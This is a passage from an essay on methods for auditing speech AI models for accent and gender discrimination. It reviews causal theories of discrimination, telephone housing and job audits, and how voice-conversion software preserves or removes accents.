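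The method also needs strong assumptions, which the legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann sets out in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019). The signal has to produce the same perception in every decision-maker, and it must not matter how that perception came about.

In the pitch case, giving fewer useful answers at a higher pitch would be sex discrimination if the model did so because it perceived the speaker as a woman. But the model may not have perceived a woman, even if human listeners did. In the models that Liu and Mitra tested, gender predictions were based on the content of a passage, not the voice. If such a model gave worse answers at a higher pitch, the cause would be something other than perceived gender.

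The vowel case fits less well. The model might perceive the speaker as Nigerian, Black, foreign or not fluent in English, and these perceptions have different consequences. It might also misrecognize "flat" and give a useless answer without inferring anything about the speaker. Nigerian speakers would still get worse service, but on Greiner and Rubin's account this would not be discrimination, because the effect does not depend on the model perceiving their group.

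### One component of a bundle

*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) treats race as a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, name, neighbourhood and dialect, rather than a single fixed trait. Because some of these elements can change, or a researcher can change them, an experiment can measure the effect of one element even if nobody can change the whole bundle. The lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) recommend elements that are part of race, closely correlated with it and possible to change. Surnames are a good example, since about 90% of people called Washington are Black and 98% of people called Yoder are white.

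Sen and Wasow also correct Greiner and Rubin on a practical point, noting that a researcher controls the signal a decision-maker receives but not what the decision-maker perceives, and can seldom observe that perception.

On this account, vowels are one element of a Nigerian accent, and the experiment measures the effect of changing them, regardless of whether the model recognises the accent, mishears the words or does something else. An auditor can test other elements, rhythm and grammar, separately. Pitch is likewise an element of gender.

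It is harder to get from there to a finding of discrimination. A model that answers high voices badly will penalise men with high voices and spare women with low ones. The bundle metaphor doesn't explain why penalising one element amounts to penalising the group, so that needs a separate argument. The philosopher Weinberger (2023) makes a similar complaint about names in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. Bertrand and Mullainathan replaced names like Emily with ones that would change what the employer believed about race, and calling a name a part of race does not explain why they chose those names over others.

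An element may also have a different effect when it is separated from the rest of its bundle. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the bundle-of-sticks metaphor implies each stick has the same effect whatever surrounds it. Few real speakers combine Nigerian vowels with the rhythm and melody of Leeds speech, so a model's reaction to a recording that does may not predict how it would treat anyone from Lagos.

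The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky raised a different doubt in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014), two years before the article appeared in print. He liked the idea of treating race as a social construct, but thought that experiments change the conditions under which people encounter and understand race, rather than race itself or one of its sticks. By this reasoning, software has put the man from Leeds in a situation where a listener may take him for a Nigerian, but it has not made him any more Nigerian.

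### A category made of social meanings

Kohler-Hausmann thinks that neither repair deals with the real difficulty. To measure the effect of a treatment, a researcher needs two cases that differ only in the treatment. On the constructivist view, which she shares with most social scientists, race consists of the social meanings and unequal relations that have grown up around features such as skin colour. The features only mark who belongs to which group. A signal of race therefore changes how a decision-maker understands everything else about a person. This means that two applicants with identical papers and different races differ in more than race, and there is no effect of race alone to measure. We could isolate such an effect only by treating race as a bodily mark like freckles, and then it would be hard to say why racial discrimination is a special kind of wrong.

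Her example is a high-school diploma. Because of segregation and neglect, schools in Black and white neighbourhoods of American cities came to differ greatly in average quality, so an employer may give a Black applicant less credit for a diploma. The researcher could give both applicants a diploma from a mostly white school, but then the Black applicant has an unusual history that may prompt other assumptions. No choice of diploma makes the two applicants differ only in race.

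Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, apply the argument to prosecutors who decide whether to charge people after an arrest. Researchers usually want to compare

Y(D = b, X = x) with Y(D = w, X = x),

where D is the suspect's perceived race, Black or white, and X is the rest of the file. Suppose that X records no earlier arrests. A prosecutor who knows that Black Americans face a higher risk of arrest may find this surprising in a Black suspect's file and unremarkable in a white suspect's. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore replace X with a variable that they call DX, which has the value bx in one file and wx in the other. It stands for the record as the record of a Black or a white person. Their notation has no term that stays the same across the comparison.

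Making two people more alike in one respect can make them less alike in another. If both files say the arrest took place in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor expects that location for the Black suspect and finds it odd for the white one.

If beliefs about class are part of perceiving race, a researcher who suppresses them by stating a degree, in order to achieve information equivalence, removes part of the treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suspect that researchers do this because they have already decided which beliefs a decision-maker may fairly act on. They regard such decisions as unavoidable but object to presenting them as statistics.

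Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audits can be compelling evidence of discrimination. She argues that they persuade us because we already believe that people with the same credentials deserve the same response, whatever their race. She calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for concepts, such as brutality, that both describe and judge an action.

In both voice cases, then, no attribute varies alone. The sentence "I'd be living there alone" does not mean quite the same in a man's voice as in a woman's, and a model might add advice about locks and street lighting only for the woman. Whether that is considerate or condescending depends on what women living alone face, which comparing the two answers cannot show. "I've just moved here" suggests another town in one accent and perhaps another country in the other, and a model might ask the speaker with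 the Nigerian accent about visas. Anyone who asks "Is the flat still free?" is entitled to a proper answer, so the moral question there is easy. Kohler-Hausmann, too, would consider a less useful answer to the altered voice discrimination, but because of that entitlement, not because the software changed only one thing.

Her argument is a strong objection to the phrase "the effect of race alone" but a weaker one to the experiments. If a name leads an employer to give less credit for a diploma, the name has still changed the employer's response, and the audit measures the size of that change.

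### A signal of the category

Weinberger defends the experiments along these lines, and accepts that race is socially constructed. On his account an audit manipulates a signal. Write C for the category, S for the signal and Y for the outcome. The category affects the outcome through the signal:

C → S → Y.

In an ordinary experiment, the researcher sets a variable to some value and cuts it off from its usual causes. In a signal manipulation, the researcher gives S the value it would have had if C had been different. For example, the applicant's race stays the same, but the name changes to one they would plausibly have had if they were white. The change in Y shows how race affects the outcome through the name only because names reliably track race in the real world.

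Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. The value of authenticity is a social construct because society decides that an original is worth more than a near-perfect copy. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see whether its price goes up, but an experimenter can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test works even though authenticity is not the same thing as the label. Likewise, race can be a social construct without being the same thing as the names that signal it.

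Weinberger also uses one of Kohler-Hausmann's examples against her. She imagines a society in which commoners step into the road to make way for Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. An anthropologist who studied the effect of capes on pedestrians would miss the point of the custom. Weinberger agrees, but adds that if you doubted whether Royals got better treatment on the pavement, you could lend a commoner a cape and stick and see whether people made way.

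A signal manipulation can hide an attribute without changing how anyone looks or sounds. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A cascaded system could allow a similar comparison for speech models, because its language model receives the words without the voice. If the language model's answers differed between speakers only when it received audio, that would suggest the voice was the cause, provided the transcripts were equally accurate for each speaker.

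In the pitch case, the raised pitch works as a signal if it leads the model, like the listeners, to identify the speaker as a woman. Worse answers would then be evidence of sex discrimination, even though the only person affected in the experiment is a man. In the vowel case, the signal depends largely on how convincingly the software changes the vowels. If listeners hear a man from Leeds imitating a Nigerian accent, the vowels do not signal that he is Nigerian.

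Weinberger's account also suggests a way to detect mishearing, because different signals of the same category should have similar effects. An auditor could have the man say in his own accent that he comes from Lagos. If the model answers him as well as before, it probably does not penalise people for being Nigerian, and the altered vowels probably caused trouble in some other way, such as by making the model mishear him.

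The account works less well as the number of signals grows. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics staged a play in which actors of the opposite sex copied Hillary Clinton's and Donald Trump's words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. This could mean that Clinton had not suffered from sexism, or that people expect women to smile more than men. A fairer test might have had the male Clinton smile less, but then other gestures would need changing too, and there is no obvious place to stop. With enough changes, asking how Clinton would have fared as a man becomes indistinguishable from asking how male politicians fare in general.

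It is easier to vary only the caller's voice in a single question about a flat than in a ten-minute conversation, where the caller also jokes, hesitates and interrupts. The question is closer to a résumé, and the conversation to a presidential debate. Weinberger also concedes that his account cannot separate race from class. Researchers must distinguish the two before choosing a signal, so his account does little to settle whether studies that vary names measure the effect of race or of class.

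### Race as a higher-level cause

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) reply to Kohler-Hausmann more directly. They summarise the difficulty in three premises. First, someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race causes worse treatment. Second, race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is modular, meaning that one can change it on its own and trace the effects. Third, race is not modular, because it is partly made up of norms about names, schools and so on. Together, these premises imply that causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

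They argue that this conclusion needs a further assumption, shared by earlier writers on both sides, that race and its constituents belong in the same model as separate variables. Suppose a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson card. Crimson and red both caused the pecking, but they are not rival causes, and nobody would try to change the card from red to blue while keeping it crimson. One model describes the card in shades, and a simpler one in broad colours. A mapping called an alignment connects the two models by assigning crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

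The simpler model is a sound abstraction if it gives the same results as the detailed one. Changing crimson to cyan in the detailed model and then translating the outcome into the simpler model must give the same result as translating first and then changing red to blue. Mossé and colleagues put race in the simpler model and its social and physical constituents in the detailed one. Changing someone's race then necessarily changes some of those constituents, but this is no more of a problem than a crimson card having to change shade to become blue.

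In practice the match need only be approximate, so the average effect of the lower-level changes should be close to nearly all of their individual effects. An auditor can check this by making a man's voice sound like a woman's in, say, four ways that differ in how much they change pitch, timbre and melody. If the four versions reduce the share of useful answers by 5, 6, 5 and 6 percentage points, the average is 5.5, and "the model gives women worse answers" is a fair summary. If the reductions are 0, 0, 1 and 21 points, the average is still 5.5, but that summary is misleading. The model is reacting to something in the fourth version, which could be a fault in the voice conversion software.

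The pitch and vowel cases each have only one version, so neither can distinguish these possibilities. The alignment is also harder to choose in the vowel case. Nigerians speak English in many ways, depending partly on their first language and schooling, so an auditor has to decide which of these count as a Nigerian accent and whether vowels alone are enough.

Mossé and colleagues leave these choices to the researcher, who must write the alignment down so that others can dispute it. With this requirement, they answer the objection that causal models cannot represent a socially constructed category. They also concede much of what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann wanted, which was for researchers to state what they take race to be.

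### Whether there is an effect and whether it is wrong

Much of this dispute comes from conflating whether the signal changed the response with whether that change was wrongful. To answer the first question, an auditor needs enough pairs and either random assignment or repeated submissions, but doesn't need information equivalence or a theory of race. Answering the second requires a view about what people are owed.

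Kohler-Hausmann's critique mostly targets the step from one to the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say outright that empirical tests of discrimination are neither impossible nor misguided. Weinberger, in turn, grants that holding qualifications fixed reflects a moral assumption that employers may consider them. The two sides still disagree about whether to call the measured difference an effect of race. Weinberger thinks giving up the causal claim would be disastrous for the law, because an employer may legally reject someone out of personal dislike but not because of race. On his view, telling these apart requires asking what would have happened if the applicant's race had been different.

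There can be more than one way to vary a single attribute. If an employer dismisses a man because he is married to a man, we can compare him with a woman married to a man. She would have kept her job, so the employer discriminated by sex. But we can also compare him with a woman married to a woman, who would have been dismissed too, so sex made no difference. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, but the first holds the spouse's sex fixed, while the second keeps the marriage same-sex. The US Supreme Court had to choose between them in 2020 and chose the first, but no experiment could have determined which to choose.

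A speaker's voice can affect a model's answer without causing harm. If someone asks a speech model for a healthy haemoglobin level, it may rightly give a lower range to a woman's voice than to a man's, because the normal ranges differ, although it ought to ask the speaker's sex in case it has guessed wrong. A model can also be unfair when the voice has no effect. If it gave every caller the same bad advice about renting on a visa, an audit would find no gap between voices, even though the advice would harm only migrants.

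In the pitch case, the dispute will be about the evidence, because there is no good reason to give a worse answer about a flat to a caller who sounds like a woman. In the vowel case, people could still disagree even if the evidence were perfect. Suppose an auditor proves that the model gave worse answers only because it misheard the altered vowels. Someone who thinks discrimination requires a belief about the group will call this a product defect, but someone who thinks a company answering the public's calls owes Nigerian callers the same service as callers from Leeds will call it discrimination.

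## Audits that put voices before human decision-makers

Résumés have no voice for an employer to mishear or dislike, so voice tests of speech models have a closer forerunner in experiments where people judged speakers they could hear but not see. The best known of the early experiments was done in Montreal and published in 1960.

### The matched-guise test

Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises* recounts how the psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues compared listeners' reactions to English and French. They translated a passage of philosophical French prose into English and recorded four bilingual men reading both versions, each about two and a half minutes long. Two other men read one version each. The researchers told listeners to expect ten voices, five in each language. Listeners heard the ten recordings in alternating languages, with the two by the same man as far apart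 as possible, and rated each speaker's personality. The researchers analysed only the ratings of the four bilinguals, whose two versions they called guises.

In a matched-guise test, one speaker records the same passage in two languages or accents, and listeners, who think they are hearing two people, rate each one. The speaker's age and vocal tract are the same in both recordings, so they cannot explain a difference in the ratings.

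Both the English-speaking and the French-speaking students in Montreal rated the English guises more favourably on most traits, and the French-speaking students rated the French guises lower than the English-speaking students did. Loyalty to one's own group cannot explain the French-speaking students' ratings, and Lambert's team thought these students had absorbed a stereotype of their own community. Laur (2016), in *Evaluational reactions to spoken French and English in Montreal*, describes a later test, from 2004, on a representative sample of Montrealers, and concludes that some of the earlier interpretations need revising.

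Lambert's team reported no sign that listeners had noticed the repeated speakers, but Soukup points out that they gave no direct evidence, such as listeners' answers. She also doubts that it matters whether listeners notice. While preparing a study in Oman, she tested her recordings on her speaker's nephew, who lived in the same house. He recognised his aunt in both languages and still rated her as much less educated, though slightly more likeable, in Baluchi than in Arabic. He was only one listener, but his ratings show that a difference between guises is not evidence that listeners thought they were hearing different people.

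A more serious objection is that speakers may not perform both guises equally naturally. Lambert's speakers knew both languages they read, but when researchers applied the method to accents, one guise was often the speaker's own accent and the other an imitation. A performer may exaggerate the features that listeners expect, or sound less confident in an accent he associates with uneducated people, so that listeners rate a caricature. The usual alternative is a verbal-guise test, in which different people each speak in their own accent. The accents are more authentic, but the speakers also differ in timbre, pace and other vocal qualities. The audit that used twelve synthetic voices to ask speech models about renting follows the verbal-guise design, because each accent had its own pair of voices.

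### One caller, three dialects

The linguist John Baugh turned the matched-guise test into an audit after his own attempts to rent a flat near San Francisco. Baugh, who is African American, grew up in inner-city Philadelphia and Los Angeles and could speak African American Vernacular English, Chicano English (a dialect associated with Mexican Americans) and Standard American English. *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) describes how he telephoned landlords who had advertised in newspapers. He called each landlord three times, at least half an hour apart, using the dialects in random order and giving a different name and return number for each. Every call began "Hello, I'm calling about the apartment you have advertised in the paper." The outcome was whether he got an appointment to view the apartment.

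| Area | White share of population | Standard American | African American Vernacular | Chicano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 57.6% | 79.3% | 61.9% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 68.7% | 72.0% | 58.3% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 71.9% | 63.5% | 53.2% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 63.1% | 48.3% | 31.9% |
| Woodside | 94.7% | 70.1% | 28.7% | 21.8% |

In Woodside, the Standard American guise got appointments more than twice as often as the African American one. In East Palo Alto, the Standard American guise did worse by 22 percentage points. Across all five areas, it led by about 7 points, an average that combines large differences in opposite directions.

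Purnell and colleagues compared these rates with 50%, which they took as the chance rate. But an unprejudiced landlord might agree to far more or far fewer than half of requests, so it makes more sense to compare the guises with one another. The gap in Woodside is too large to be due to chance. The published total there is 87 calls, and the three percentages correspond to whole numbers of appointments (61, 25 and 19) only if Baugh made 87 calls in each dialect. Purnell and colleagues do not report how often the same landlord accepted one guise and refused another, which would have allowed a more precise test.

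Baugh held the speaker and the opening sentence fixed, but the rest of each call was a live conversation, and the caller was a researcher who knew the hypothesis. The caller's expectations may have affected how they behaved, which is a long-standing concern about testers in face-to-face audits.

To check whether Baugh's guises were exaggerated stereotypes, the researchers mixed recordings of them with recordings of other speakers of the three dialects. They asked 421 Stanford students to guess each speaker's ethnicity and gender from one sentence. The students identified Baugh correctly 84% of the time in his African American guise, 91% in his Chicano guise and 86% in his Standard guise, about as often as they identified the other speakers. This shows that listeners could tell which group each guise was meant to represent, but it is weaker evidence against caricature, because a caricature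 should also be easy to identify. The students recognised Baugh as Hispanic more often than they did either of the two other Chicano English speakers whose scores the paper gives (86% and 79%).

The researchers also cut out the word "hello", which lasted about 0.4 seconds, and played it to 50 white students in Delaware. The students identified the dialect correctly 72% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The rate was 88% for Standard American, 80% for Chicano and only 46% for African American English, which they often took for Standard. Purnell and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the Chicano guise got the fewest appointments in four of the five areas. Landlords may have found it easier to recognise as non-standard. If so, the comparison between the two minority dialects reflects Baugh's performance and can't show whether landlords discriminate more against Hispanic or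 Black callers.

Using the same speaker also doesn't guarantee the same voice. Purnell and colleagues took 28 acoustic measurements of each "hello", and four differed significantly between dialects. One was the amount of noise in the voice relative to its musical tone, which reflects voice quality more than pronunciation. With 28 measurements, we would expect one or two to differ by chance, so this is only a hint that Baugh changed more than his accent.

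### Student callers in Philadelphia

*Use of black English and racial discrimination in urban housing markets*, by Massey and Lundy, reports an audit from the spring of 1999 in which students made 474 calls about 79 rental units in and around Philadelphia. Some students spoke white middle-class English, some spoke standard English with a Black accent, and others spoke Black English Vernacular, an older name for the dialect that Baugh used. Each group included men and women, so there were six kinds of caller, and the calls averaged six per unit.

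The callers had identical life histories, incomes and rent requirements. The speakers differed, and so did the wording, because the class rewrote its script to suit each way of speaking. Massey gave The Daily Pennsylvanian two examples of the cues that landlords reacted to, one in grammar (leaving the verb "to be" unconjugated) and one in pronunciation (saying "axe" for "ask").

According to Penn Today's *Speech patterns trigger housing discrimination*, 76% of the men who spoke white middle-class English eventually got an offer to see an apartment, compared with 63% of men with a Black accent and 44% of men who spoke Black English Vernacular. For women the figures were 60%, 57% and 38%. Offers fell by 13 points for men and 3 for women between the white and Black accents, and by 19 points for both sexes between the Black accent and the full dialect. These differences don't establish that grammar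 matters more than accent, because the voices also changed at each step, and with only about 79 calls behind each percentage, the 3-point difference could easily be chance.

Agents also treated callers differently once they were on the phone. Penn Today's *University of Pennsylvania Study Finds Evidence Of Telephone-Based Discrimination in Housing Rentals* reports that agents raised credit as a possible problem with 3% of white middle-class men, but with 21% of middle-class and 23% of lower-class Black women. They also charged lower-class Black women an average of $32 more per application than white middle-class men. An auditor who recorded only whether callers got an answer would have missed these disparities. The difference between whether callers got an answer and how agents treated them resembles the one between quality-of-service disparity and content-level bias in speech models.

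Nearly half of the calls first reached voicemail, which let agents screen callers by not calling back. In these cases the agent reacted to a recording, much as a speech model does. The students left at least three messages before giving up. Like Baugh, they knew what the audit was for. They were taking a research methods course, and Massey, writing for the Population Reference Bureau (2000), says he designed the project to study racial discrimination over the telephone.

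### Dialect and neighbourhood in Knoxville

Wright and McGowan (2017), in *Voice discrimination in the housing market*, announced a replication of Baugh's audit that would address possible concerns about its method. Kelly Wright's audit appeared in the journal *Language* in 2023. She called the managers of 90 advertised rentals in three neighbourhoods of Knoxville, Tennessee, and asked about the unit and the area. Wright, who describes herself as a mixed-race Black woman from Knoxville, used her own three dialects, African American Language, Mainstream US English and Southern American. This kept the speaker constant without imitation, which weakens the caricature objection, although she too knew the purpose of the calls.

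The two non-standard voices got significantly better outcomes in neighbourhoods whose residents matched the group that listeners associate with the dialect. African American Language, for example, did better in a zip code with many Black residents. This agrees with what Baugh found in East Palo Alto more than twenty years earlier, in a different part of the country. An auditor who called only one neighbourhood could have reported a penalty, an advantage or no difference for the same voice.

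Wright also had listeners rate the three voices, all produced by one woman, on qualities that rental professionals had called desirable in a national survey. As she explains in the University of Michigan's *It's Good to Hear Your Voice*, Mainstream US English got the best ratings overall, and Southern American was equal or close to it in several categories. Listeners found African American Language pleasant, but also the least trustworthy, least attractive and least confident of the three.

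The listeners formed these impressions without identifying the speaker's race accurately or consistently. This complicates Greiner and Rubin's account of perceived race, since a property manager could turn Wright down for sounding untrustworthy without having decided that she was Black.

### Answering machines in Marseille

In *Accent As a Cause Of Discrimination*, Reynaud added a voice to a résumé audit. In 2016 and 2017 he sent 1,972 applications for 493 restaurant jobs in and around Marseille, four for each job. Employers who called an applicant reached an answering machine, and Reynaud recorded whether they left a message after hearing the greeting. One of the four greetings was in the accent of the city's deprived areas, and the other three were in standard French.

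Reynaud chose the voices by playing 14 recordings to 56 economics students and asking what sort of background each suggested. None of the students wrote that a voice was hard to understand. He chose four different speakers, whose greetings had almost the same content, and varied the wording slightly so that employers would not suspect a study. Every employer who reached the same applicant heard the same recording, so a live caller's behaviour could not affect the result.

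Employers telephoned applicants 327 times. They left a message 85.7% of the time after hearing the deprived-area accent and 93.4% of the time after hearing a standard one, a statistically significant gap of 7.7 percentage points. Reynaud found a gap of 10.6 points for waiters, significant only at the 10% level, and no significant gap for cooks. He concluded that the discrimination comes from customers, because waiters, unlike cooks, talk to them.

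The gap depends on only 12 missing messages out of 84 for the deprived-area accent and 16 out of 243 for the others. Cooks had a gap too, of 5.5 points, and the difference between the two jobs is well within the margin of error, so the evidence that customers are responsible is weak. Only one person spoke with the deprived-area accent, and employers may have disliked something else about his voice. The paper is also a draft with several results missing. Its most useful contribution is the method, which obtains a real decision about a fixed recording from an employer who doesn't know about the study.

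### Seventy-two workers in two voices

In a matched-guise test, one speaker records every accent and may have to imitate some of them. A verbal-guise test uses people with real accents, so the speaker changes along with the accent. Taveras, Tonguc and colleagues (2025), in *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs*, avoided both problems by recording people in their own accents and then using software to give all the men one standard voice and all the women another.

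The researchers first recruited 522 people in the United States to act as workers. Each took a 15-question test in mathematics and another in verbal reasoning, and read out a short paragraph about whether they preferred coffee or tea, which ice cream they liked and how they felt about yellow. The paragraph followed a template, so nobody's grammar or vocabulary could reveal how well they knew English. The researchers then picked 72 of these people, six for each combination of gender, ethnicity (Asian, Hispanic or white) and accent (foreign or not).

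Another 1,472 people acted as employers. They saw a worker's age, gender, ethnicity and education, listened to the paragraph and guessed the worker's score on one of the tests. The closer the guess, the better their chance of winning $4.20. Taveras and colleagues randomly assigned each employer to one of two versions of the recordings:

- In the accent-revealed arm, speech-to-speech conversion replaced the worker's timbre with that of the standard voice but kept the pronunciation, intonation and pace.
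- In the accent-masked arm, the same standard voice read a transcript of the worker's recording in a neutral US accent.

The employers in this experiment already knew each worker's ethnicity from the profile, whereas a landlord who spoke to Baugh could only guess his race from his voice. A worker's accent could still suggest to employers that the worker was an immigrant, but it was not their only clue to ethnicity.

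### The accent-masked arm

The foreign-accented workers differed from the rest in more than accent, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have been misleading. The accented workers were about four years older on average. Among white workers, 42% of the accented group had a degree, compared with 67% of the others. Employers could see these differences on the profiles and might have expected lower scores from some workers even without hearing their voices.

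The second arm measures how much such differences matter. Write Y for the average score that employers guess. The effect of revealing the accent is then a difference in differences:

effect = [Y(accented, revealed) − Y(unaccented, revealed)] − [Y(accented, masked) − Y(unaccented, masked)].

Suppose employers in the masked arm, where all the workers sound American, guess 9.2 correct answers for the accented workers and 9.5 for the others. This gap of −0.3 must come from the workers' profiles, what they said about coffee, or chance. In the revealed arm, employers guess 8.5 and 9.4, a gap of −0.9, so the accent accounts for the additional −0.6.

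Taveras and colleagues estimated this with a regression:

Y = β₀ + β₁(Accent × Revealed) + β₂Accent + β₃Revealed + controls + error.

Accent is 1 for a worker with a foreign accent and 0 otherwise, and Revealed is 1 if the employer hears the worker's own pronunciation. In the example, β₂ is −0.3, the gap between accented and unaccented workers when everyone sounds American. β₃ is −0.1, the fall in the guesses for unaccented workers when converted recordings replace computer-generated ones, perhaps because conversion makes any voice sound a little odd. β₁, the effect of interest, is −0.6.

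The same 72 people, with the same profiles and the same words, appear in both arms, so differences between workers cancel if they affect employers' guesses equally in both arms. This applies to differences that nobody measured as well as to those on the profile. But some differences may affect guesses more in one arm than in the other. For example, an employer who hears a foreign accent might assume that the worker's degree came from a foreign university and give it less weight. That effect would become part of β₁, because it occurs only when the employer hears the accent. The masked arm therefore does not produce information equivalence.

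A test that plays one script to a speech model in several accents needs such an arm less, because the question is the same in every voice. The arm would become useful if an auditor used recordings of real users, who ask about different things in different words.

### Gaps in beliefs and in pay

Revealing a foreign accent lowered employers' guesses of workers' scores, out of 15, by 0.33 points in mathematics (4.6% of the workers' average score) and 0.66 points in verbal reasoning (6.7%). The mathematics questions used very few words, and employers had seen a sample question, so they had little reason to think weak English would lower the mathematics score.

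In a separate task, employers stated the most they would pay to hire a worker. A computer drew a wage at random, and the employer hired the worker at that wage if it was no higher than the stated maximum. Employers who hired a worker earned 14 cents for each question the worker had answered correctly, minus the wage. Under these rules, employers do best by stating what they think the worker is worth. Revealing the accent lowered the maximum by 3.0 cents (3.5%) in mathematics and 7.2 cents (7.9%) in verbal reasoning.

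This task also helps to distinguish doubt about ability from dislike. An employer who expects a worker to give one fewer correct answer should offer 14 cents less, and one who also dislikes accented workers should offer less still. The gaps in beliefs implied pay gaps of about 3.1 and 10.0 cents. The actual gaps were no larger, so there is no sign that dislike lowered offers further. But employers never had to work with or speak to the person they hired, and Taveras and colleagues expect that longer, two-way contact could make personal preferences matter more.

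Some employers also saw how the worker had done on five of the fifteen questions. Among them, the pay gap disappeared in mathematics, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 3 cents. The gap remained in verbal reasoning, at 10.2 cents or 16%, where employers seem to have trusted the accent more than a direct sample of the worker's performance.

Taveras and colleagues conclude that these beliefs were largely inaccurate, but their evidence for this is less convincing. The workers with foreign accents did score lower, by 0.92 points in mathematics and 0.81 in verbal reasoning. Both gaps are larger than the gaps in employers' guesses caused by revealing the accent, though they are imprecise because there were only 72 workers. The researchers' main argument is that the accent gap hardly changed when they controlled for each worker's true score. But the same workers appeared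 in both arms, so their scores cancel out of the comparison, and controlling for them would have made almost no difference even if employers had been exactly right about the relationship between accent and ability.

### Pace and the definition of an accent

The conversion kept each worker's pace, while the computer-generated versions were more uniform. If people with foreign accents read more slowly or hesitated more, employers heard this only in the revealed arm, and any reaction to it counts towards the accent effect. Taveras and colleagues got similar results when they controlled for paragraph length and clip duration. But duration is a rough measure, since a steady slow reader and a fast one who stumbles can take equally long. Whether pace is a confound depends on how broadly accent is defined, and definitions usually include rhythm.

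Comparison with the masked arm also can't correct for a fault that affects only some converted recordings. If the software distorted foreign pronunciations more than American ones, the accented workers would sound worse only in the revealed arm, and the distortion would appear in the regression as an effect of their accents.

The researchers classified workers' accents by running the converted recordings through ELSA, a program that helps English learners improve their pronunciation by comparing them with native speakers. Workers who scored below 90% on either pronunciation or intonation counted as accented. Someone with 89% on one scale therefore fell into a different group from someone with 91% on both, though few employers could have heard the difference. The researchers found the same general pattern when they used the lower of the two scores instead of the cut-off.

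The researchers sought out native speakers of Chinese, Spanish and other languages, but both measures average over all their accents. In mathematics, the gap in beliefs appeared for Hispanic and white workers but was small and not statistically significant for Asian workers. Employers may have reacted to the particular accent or to its combination with the ethnicity on the profile, but with twelve accented workers in each ethnic group, it would be hard to tell which.

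## What voice conversion changes and what it leaves alone

Voice conversion replaces a speaker's timbre but usually keeps the pronunciation, so Taveras and colleagues could give all their male workers the same voice and still let employers hear each man's accent. The method therefore works well for only some tests of speech models.

### Inside a conversion system

*Zero-shot Voice Conversion with Diffusion Transformers* (Liu, 2024) describes Seed-VC, a system that needs only a short sample of the target voice. Suppose the source recording is a man asking "Is the flat still free?" and the target sample is a woman talking about something else. The conversion has four steps.

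1. A content encoder turns the man's recording into a sequence of numerical representations, one for each short stretch of sound. Seed-VC takes this encoder from Whisper, a speech recogniser, because a system trained to transcribe keeps what distinguishes words and discards much of the rest.
2. A speaker encoder summarises the woman's sample as a single list of numbers, called a speaker embedding. It comes from a model that learned, from over 200,000 speakers, to tell whether two recordings are of the same person.
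3. A decoder combines the man's content with the woman's embedding to produce a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. Seed-VC's decoder starts from random noise and refines it until it fits both inputs.
4. A vocoder turns the spectrogram into audio.

A single embedding describes a voice too coarsely. When Liu gave the decoder the target's whole sample as well as the embedding, the similarity between the converted speech and the target rose from 0.79 to 0.87, where 1 means identical.

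Voice conversion mostly preserves the words. A recogniser's word error rate rose from 8.0% on the original recordings to 12.0% after conversion, compared with 15.5% and 19.0% for two competing systems. An auditor who compares a person's own recording with a converted one is therefore also comparing clean speech with slightly damaged speech.

Systems differ in how they treat pitch. Wellington, Liu and Yamagishi (2025), in *Quantifying Source Speaker Leakage in One-to-One Voice Conversion*, used a system that extracts the source's pitch separately and passes it to the final stage, so the output can follow the source's melody. Seed-VC has no separate pitch input for ordinary speech, but its singing version does. That version raises the pitch by an octave when it converts a man's voice to a woman's, which keeps the song in key but would be too much for speech. Men's speaking voices average roughly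 120 hertz and women's roughly 200, a difference of about nine semitones. An octave would take the average man to 240. If the pitch stays too low, listeners may not hear the voice as a woman's. Some researchers make gender-neutralised voices on purpose, but this ambiguity weakens a comparison of men with women.

### Why the accent usually survives

The content encoder represents the sounds a speaker made. If a man from Leeds pronounces "bus" with the vowel of "put", the encoder's output reflects that vowel, and the decoder reproduces it in the target woman's timbre. The converted speech also follows his recording moment by moment, so it keeps his pace and pauses.

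Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Accent Identification via Voice Conversion and Non-Timbral Embeddings*, tested how well accents remain after voice conversion. They used two systems, RVC and kNN-VC, to convert recordings in 13 accents of English into four randomly chosen voices each. The converted speech barely resembled the original speakers, with similarity scores of 0.18 and 0.19. An accent classifier still identified the original accent 48% of the time after RVC and 50% after kNN-VC. It gets only about 56% right on unprocessed recordings, and guessing would give 8%, so most of the accent information it could recognise remained after conversion.

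Engineers use this property to create training data. *Zero-Shot Accent Conversion using Pseudo Siamese Disentanglement Network* (2022) used voice conversion to produce examples with the same accent in different timbres. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) similarly gave the timbre of healthy speakers to speech impaired by dysarthria, a disorder that affects articulation.

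But some systems do remove accents. A second study by Bakari's team, *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026), examined systems that disguise a speaker's identity. The classifier recognised the accent in 57% of the original recordings. The rate fell to 28% with a system that rebuilds speech from compressed audio codes, and to 10% with one that transcribes the speech and has a new voice read the transcript. It fell to 8%, no better than guessing, with a third system that forces the content into a limited set of units to separate it from the voice.

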